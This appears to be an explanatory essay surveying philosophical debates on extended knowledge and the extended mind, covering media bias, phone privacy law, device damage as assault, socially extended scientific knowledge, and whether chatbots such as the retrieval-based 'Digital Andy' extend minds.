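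Alfano and Skorburg are most concerned about what they call the Darfur Inference, in which people conclude that something is unimportant because they don't recognise it. (In the opposite, the Kardashian Inference, people conclude that something is important because they do recognise it.) If a newspaper never covers a group that has something important to say, its readers will tend to assume that the group has nothing to say. Alfano and Skorburg call this an epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers. Fricker concentrates on the prejudices of listeners, but Alfano and Skorburg hold the media more responsible, because even readers who work hard to correct their own biases can end up with a biased picture. Careful checking is little help here because readers don't know which stories are missing, whereas a driver given a wrong instruction can compare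 it with a road sign.

They consider the media scaffolding, a category between embedded and extended cognition, and not part of anyone's mind. People built the media and sometimes influence what they cover, but the media influence people much more reliably than the reverse. During the 2016 Republican primaries, they warned that anyone who inferred from Donald Trump's heavy coverage that he would win the nomination would probably be wrong, but he won it.

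### Searching a phone, or breaking one

In *New humans?*, the book's last chapter, Carter, Clark and Palermos (2018) ask how little a person needs to be justified in relying on a device. They answer in their abstract that existing and future technologies can make extended knowledge possible. Palermos had proposed a minimal standard in 2014. As Clark describes it, a person's abilities must be connected closely enough that she would notice if something were wrong, and she can trust the results as long as she has no reason for doubt. Clark read this as requiring conscious noticing, and in 2015 he thought even this was too demanding.

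The chapter then turns to ethics and law. If a phone is part of its owner's mind, the law shouldn't treat it like the other things in her pocket. The US Supreme Court had moved in that direction in *Riley v. California* (2014), when it unanimously sided with a man whose phone the police had searched without a warrant after arresting him. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". But the ruling doesn't depend on extended cognition. Justice Samuel Alito stressed in his concurring opinion how much information phones hold, which is a reason to keep them private whether or not they are part of the mind.

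Duties would change too, because people often escape blame for what they didn't know. In the NDPR review's example, someone can't be held responsible for failing to give a stranger CPR if she doesn't know how. If her phone's search engine is part of what she knows, she may lose that excuse. The example is difficult because finding the instructions doesn't give anyone the skill. And if a quick search would have helped, we can blame her for failing to search, without claiming that she already knew the answer.

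In 2016, Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, went further and argued that breaking someone's device could be a personal assault. They reason that intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for her mental faculties is assault, and that if extended cognition is true, a properly integrated device can be such a part. To decide what is integrated, they require continuous feedback in both directions between the person and the device, instead of using the trust-and-glue conditions. This requirement excludes a shopping list or a stored phone number. Record and Miller note that it appears to exclude Otto's notebook as well.

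Carter and Palermos imagine a hacker whose malware ruins two laptops. One is new. The owner of the other has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit the way he works. They argue that only the second owner has been assaulted. They also discuss Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist who hears colours through a device fixed into his skull. The UK Passport Agency let him wear it in his passport photo, and in 2012 police officers at a demonstration tried to pull it off. Carter and Palermos ask us to suppose that the officers had damaged the device and scrambled his sense of colour without injuring his body. Many people would call that assault, but the case doesn't do much to support the claim about the laptop, because pulling at something fixed to a man's skull uses force against his body whether or not his mind extends into it.

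One objection they consider is that people can replace a broken device and restore their data from a backup. They reply that bionic limbs may one day be replaceable too, and that destroying one would still be more than property damage. They accept that backups weaken the case for today's hardware, but say that the same problem then arises with attacks on the online accounts where people keep the backups. They conclude only that extended assault deserves serious consideration.

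Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, objects that treating damage to a device as personal assault adds nothing of moral importance. Either "assault" is just a new label that follows from accepting extended cognition, or the argument wrongly assumes that the right against assault protects people more strongly than the right against property damage. According to the abstract, the extended mind is also not a reliable basis for legal protection. Carter and Palermos's most sympathetic examples are people with dementia or brain damage who use their phones as a substitute for memory. Destroying such a phone could do its owner terrible harm, but a court could punish the act severely for that harm without first deciding whether the phone is part of the owner's mind.

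## What did reviewers and later philosophers make of the book?

Deborah Tollefsen, a philosopher known for her work on group minds, reviewed the book for NDPR in December 2018. She praised the contributors for their sustained work on what makes a resource part of someone's thinking, which gives readers a full picture of the objections to the trust-and-glue conditions and the attempts to repair those conditions. She called the book's assessment of its own subject "brutally honest" and concluded that "extended knowledge doesn't come easy" even if minds do extend.

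Epistemologists have mostly stayed neutral about what beliefs are and where they are located. Tollefsen thinks the book and its companion volume leave little room for this neutrality. That seems right about Wheeler's case of the person who remembers only where a fact is saved, but in many other cases a person has knowledge no matter where her mind stops. In *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* (2022), Pritchard describes a scientist who maps deep space with the Hubble telescope. At first the telescope only supports her own abilities, and he calls what she learns technologically facilitated knowledge. After long practice she may use it as fluently as her eyes and talk about "seeing" the cosmos, and then he counts the telescope as part of her thinking. She has knowledge at both stages, so someone asking only whether she knows can stay neutral about where her mind stops.

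The library magazine CHOICE called the collection "timely and extremely relevant". In 2019 Robin McKenna published a ten-page critical notice of it in *Analysis*, the journal in which Clark and Chalmers had introduced Otto.

### The theories the book left out

Tollefsen's main complaint in NDPR was that the contributors rely too heavily on virtue reliabilism and on Clark and Chalmers's version of the extended mind. She named several alternatives, starting with Goldman's process reliabilism, which has no ability condition. She thought this theory would suit extended cognition well once its supporters allowed the process to run outside the body. The theory would also bring back an old problem, since the thermometer in TrueTemp's head is a reliable process too.

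She also asked about tracking and safety theories. On Robert Nozick's tracking theory, a person knows something only if, roughly, they wouldn't have believed it had it been false. A safety theory, such as Williamson's, requires that their belief couldn't easily have been false. Neither requirement depends on where the believer's abilities are located, so a careful Otto might meet both. But safety alone is too easy to satisfy, since the beliefs of the person with the broken thermometer and the hidden helper couldn't easily be false either. Cases like this led Pritchard to combine a condition against luck with the ability condition, a view he defends in his chapter. The book therefore has more to do with safety than Tollefsen suggests, and Adams's chapter relies on tracking.

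The other gap she identified concerns the theory of mind. Clark and Chalmers appealed to parity with the brain, but later defenders of the extended mind, including Menary, hold that a tool can be part of someone's thinking because it adds something the brain lacks. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) calls this the "second wave" of the theory. This view would affect Carter and Kallestrup's puzzle about circularity, because their suggested exemption for replacements wouldn't cover a tool that adds a new capacity.

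Tollefsen's last suggestion was enactivism, which explains cognition through an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. Daniel Hutto, the enactivist she cites, holds that basic minds have no content. If he is right, Aizawa's test for cognition wrongly excludes those minds.

### Are other people better candidates than devices?

Tollefsen ended her review by saying that she finds extension to other minds much more plausible than extension to artefacts, and that many of the chapters seem to support her. She had defended this view for over a decade. She also wrote a chapter with Palermos for the companion volume, and the NDPR review of that volume says the chapter is about the know-how of groups such as orchestras and dance troupes. Clark and Chalmers had already allowed in 1998 that one member of an unusually interdependent couple might do for the other what the notebook does for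 Otto, but Tollefsen goes further by treating people as more plausible extensions of the mind than notebooks.

Adams gives her the most striking support. He and Aizawa had long held that cognition requires non-derived content, which Otto's notebook lacks but another person's thoughts have. Adams therefore looks for knowledge partly made up of things in someone else's head and finds a candidate in shared intentions. Suppose two people intend to carry a sofa upstairs together. On his account, what they intend is partly made up of what is in each other's heads, and they know what they intend by keeping track of it. Since they hold and track the intention jointly, he concludes that they also know it jointly.

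Adams puts this tentatively, and it covers very little of what people know. It doesn't apply to a man who relies on his wife to remember addresses, because a museum's location isn't something the couple intend. It is also unclear why her intention should be part of his knowledge rather than something he knows about. Olle Blomberg's chapter in the companion volume adds to this doubt. Many philosophers think that people who act intentionally must know what they are doing without observing it, and Blomberg argues that this requirement faces insurmountable difficulties when people act together. One natural explanation is that partners have to watch each other to know what they are doing together. If so, each learns of the other's intentions by perception, which is how Smithies says Otto learns what is in his notebook.

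Hutton's chapter gives Tollefsen less support. Hutton reads Xunzi as trusting the tradition of the sages because many generations tested and improved it. Hutton compares the sages with modern research teams, which some philosophers regard as knowers themselves. But members of a research team respond to one another, whereas a sage who died centuries ago can't respond to a later one. Philosophers often require two-way interaction to prevent cognitive bloat, and Hutton points out that this requirement may also exclude traditions. A dead sage meets it no better than Otto's notebook does, and perhaps less well, since Otto can add to the notebook and correct it.

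Several contributors, including Battaly, found cases involving other people promising, but none of their reasons amounts to a general argument that people are better candidates than devices.

### Who takes the blame for a colleague?

K. Brad Wray argues for nearly the opposite ranking in *How Far Can Extended Knowledge Be Extended?* (2018), the first chapter of the companion volume. He starts from Pritchard's 2010 account of extended knowledge, which requires that a person's belief be attributable to her cognitive ability and that she take responsibility for it. Wray accepts that someone who relies on a notebook or a telescope can meet both conditions, but he argues that scientists who rely on one another can't. His examples include James Watson and Francis Crick, the large physics laboratories CERN and Fermilab, and medical research. When a member of a team is found to have falsified evidence,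 the others insist that only that person is to blame. Wray takes this as evidence that they never accepted responsibility for their colleague's part of the work. The problem doesn't arise for an astronomer using a telescope, because a telescope can't be blamed.

Pritchard replied in his 2022 article by distinguishing three kinds of social knowledge. He illustrated the first two with a scientist who needs to know how her equipment is calibrated.

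1. In socially facilitated knowledge, she takes a colleague's word for the calibration readings. She knows the colleague's credentials and track record and would notice an obvious error, so her own abilities still do a significant part of the work.
2. In socially extended knowledge, the two have worked together closely for years and trust each other deeply, and each constantly responds to what the other does. The colleague's thinking has become part of her cognitive process, but she is still the one who knows.
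3. In distributed knowledge, the knower is the group. In the most interesting cases none of its members has the knowledge individually.

Pritchard argues that Wray's objection does not apply to the second kind, because there the individual remains responsible for what she believes. He explains the fabricator's case separately, arguing that someone who makes up results contributes nothing to the team's successes. That person was never part of anyone's extended process, although the others reasonably thought otherwise. When they learn of the fraud and refuse the blame, they are correcting a mistake about who was contributing.

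This works well for fraud but less well for honest errors. If my eyesight fails, the mistake is mine, and I can't treat my eyes as separate from me just for that occasion. If a trusted colleague is part of my thinking in the same way, her honest misreading of a dial should be my mistake too, but many scientists would say it was hers alone. Pritchard could answer that most colleagues are only sources of facilitated knowledge, and in *Symposium on Pritchard’s Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* he suggests that this is true of many supposed examples of extended knowledge. This answer protects his account, but it leaves fewer cases in which one person's mind extends into another's.

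Pritchard thinks Wray's objection has more force against distributed knowledge. Defenders of group knowledge often cite the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina's study of experiments in high-energy physics, where very large teams work in different places and nobody has overall responsibility. The teams coordinate through steering groups, workshops and informal "meetings after the meeting". Pritchard points out that each physicist may know the result individually while depending heavily on the others, so the team need not be the only knower. If the team is a separate knower, he adds, it must also have beliefs of its own. He argues that defenders of distributed knowledge have to show why one of the two weaker descriptions is inadequate, though he doesn't claim to have refuted their view.

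In the 2022 article, Pritchard also concedes that Otto, the original example, may not be a genuine case of extended cognition. He doubts that anyone can use a notebook as fluently as biological memory, however well they integrate it, and he worries that a lower standard would let in far too much technology. He suggests that a better example would be an imagined device so closely tied to the brain that its user often doesn't notice it. He cites both the 2018 collection and its companion as reading on extended knowledge, and his long answer to Wray shows that the companion volume influenced the later debate.

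### Can a chatbot be part of its user's mind?

Like Wray's scientists, a chatbot answers others' questions, reports results and sometimes fabricates them. Clark wrote in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that humans by nature build thinking systems out of biological and non-biological parts. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he holds that AI can in principle be part of such a system. He also recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical practices to ensure that handing over some of our thinking improves our own thinking rather than degrading it. In 2015 he had relied mainly on unconscious checking by the brain. His newer advice seems to ask for more deliberate care, which brings him closer to Record and Miller.

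*Doom Researching* compares several ways a researcher might use AI. She might ask it to find a reference or convert a unit, and make the judgements herself. She might read its summary instead of the literature. Or she might let it decide which questions matter and what to conclude. The trust-and-glue conditions don't separate these cases, because she could have the same program open all day and trust it equally in all of them. The ability condition looks more useful, since her abilities contribute very little in the last case. But if the program is part of her abilities, as a defender of extended cognition might say, its work becomes hers and she gets the credit. Vaesen's baggage inspector case raised the same difficulty, but it is more serious here because the AI does nearly all the thinking.

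*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that most chatbots don't extend the mind when people use them well. On its account, teams of humans and AI go wrong mainly because the humans accept the AI's answers automatically. Automatic acceptance is one of the trust-and-glue conditions, so a well-used chatbot is "consulted, not extended". On this view, as in Record and Miller's earlier account of GPS, only the careless user's mind is extended. The conclusion depends on a strict reading of the condition. Clark wrote only that people shouldn't *usually* examine what the resource supplies, and Pritchard notes that this allows some scrutiny, since people sometimes question their memories too.

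The paper recommends a looser idea that José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed in 2019. A tool can count as one of their "AI extenders" even if its user doesn't automatically accept its output. Unlike Otto's notebook, AI extenders adapt to their users and have considerable abilities of their own, which brings new risks. Users may lose the skill that the AI extends, become dependent on the AI, or be manipulated through it. This approach focuses less on whether a chatbot is literally part of the mind than on what the person and the AI achieve together and what the person can still do alone. Researchers can measure both of these, unlike the location of a belief.

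A language model (the kind of AI system behind a chatbot) composes new text, whereas Otto's notebook gives back what he wrote. Some models also write out their reasoning, and *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which applies extended cognition to what companies know for legal purposes, warns that it is often unclear whether this reasoning contributed to the answer. Unlike a driver with GPS, someone who conscientiously reads through it may therefore be checking something that had no part in producing the result.

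Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the term "midtended cognition" for some of these cases because the contributions of person and machine are so hard to separate. Midtended cognition lies between work that a person directs from within and extended processes that bring in outside resources. Their idea makes credit harder to assign, since applying the ability condition depends on being able to say roughly how much of a success is due to the person's own ability.

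*Hallucinating with AI* treats the extended mind as one of a family of theories that see thinking as spread over people and artefacts to varying degrees. It applies them to delusions that develop between a person and a chatbot. The 2018 collection is mostly about devices' successes, but if a chatbot is so well integrated that its successes count as the user's, its errors should too.

### Digital Andy and his notebook

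Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, asked whether an AI system could itself have something like an extended mind. They built Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They divided 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, into short passages and stored them in an online database. When someone asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and sends them to the language model GPT-3.5, along with the question and an instruction to answer as Clark. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, leaves the model unchanged, so the database resembles Otto's notebook.

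The team put twenty questions to the model with and without the database. Asked "Who is Otto?", the ordinary model gave the Germanic origins of the name, while the model with the database identified the man with the notebook. But the model also answered correctly without the database when the team told it to impersonate Clark, so its training data probably covered his work. This makes Digital Andy unlike Otto, who has the museum's address only in his notebook.

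Smart and colleagues decided that the overlap doesn't matter as long as the outside information shapes the answer on that occasion. Inga could look up the address in a notebook even though she remembers it, and someone who can multiply 777 by 999 in her head may still use pen and paper. In this case, the database seems to have shaped the answer. Clark has written about the Dark Room Problem, which asks why a brain that tries to avoid surprises doesn't seek out a dark, empty room. The model connected this problem with predictive processing only when it had the database.

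They found a second difference more serious. Otto opens his notebook himself, whereas Digital Andy never looks anything up, because the app fetches the passages and supplies them. One could equally say that the language model is part of the *app's* extended machinery. They therefore concluded that Digital Andy isn't an extended system, though the three disagree about how much the difference matters. They also put the question to Digital Andy, which is built from Clark's writings and so is hardly an independent source, and it answered that someone else could do the fetching.

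The objection no longer holds for newer systems that determine when to look up outside information. Smart and colleagues mention versions of ChatGPT that search the web without being explicitly told to, and they leave open whether such systems have extended minds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites their work in discussing whether chatbots meet the trust-and-glue conditions, but that question concerns the people who use chatbots, and Digital Andy can't settle it.

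Smart and Clark both contributed to the 2018 collection, but *ChatGPT, extended* doesn't cite it and has little to do with knowledge. Its three authors don't commit to the view that a language model has beliefs, and they suggest that doubtful readers think of the database as extending a computation instead. The ability condition applies only to believers, so a model without beliefs couldn't know where the museum is, even if it looked up the address itself.
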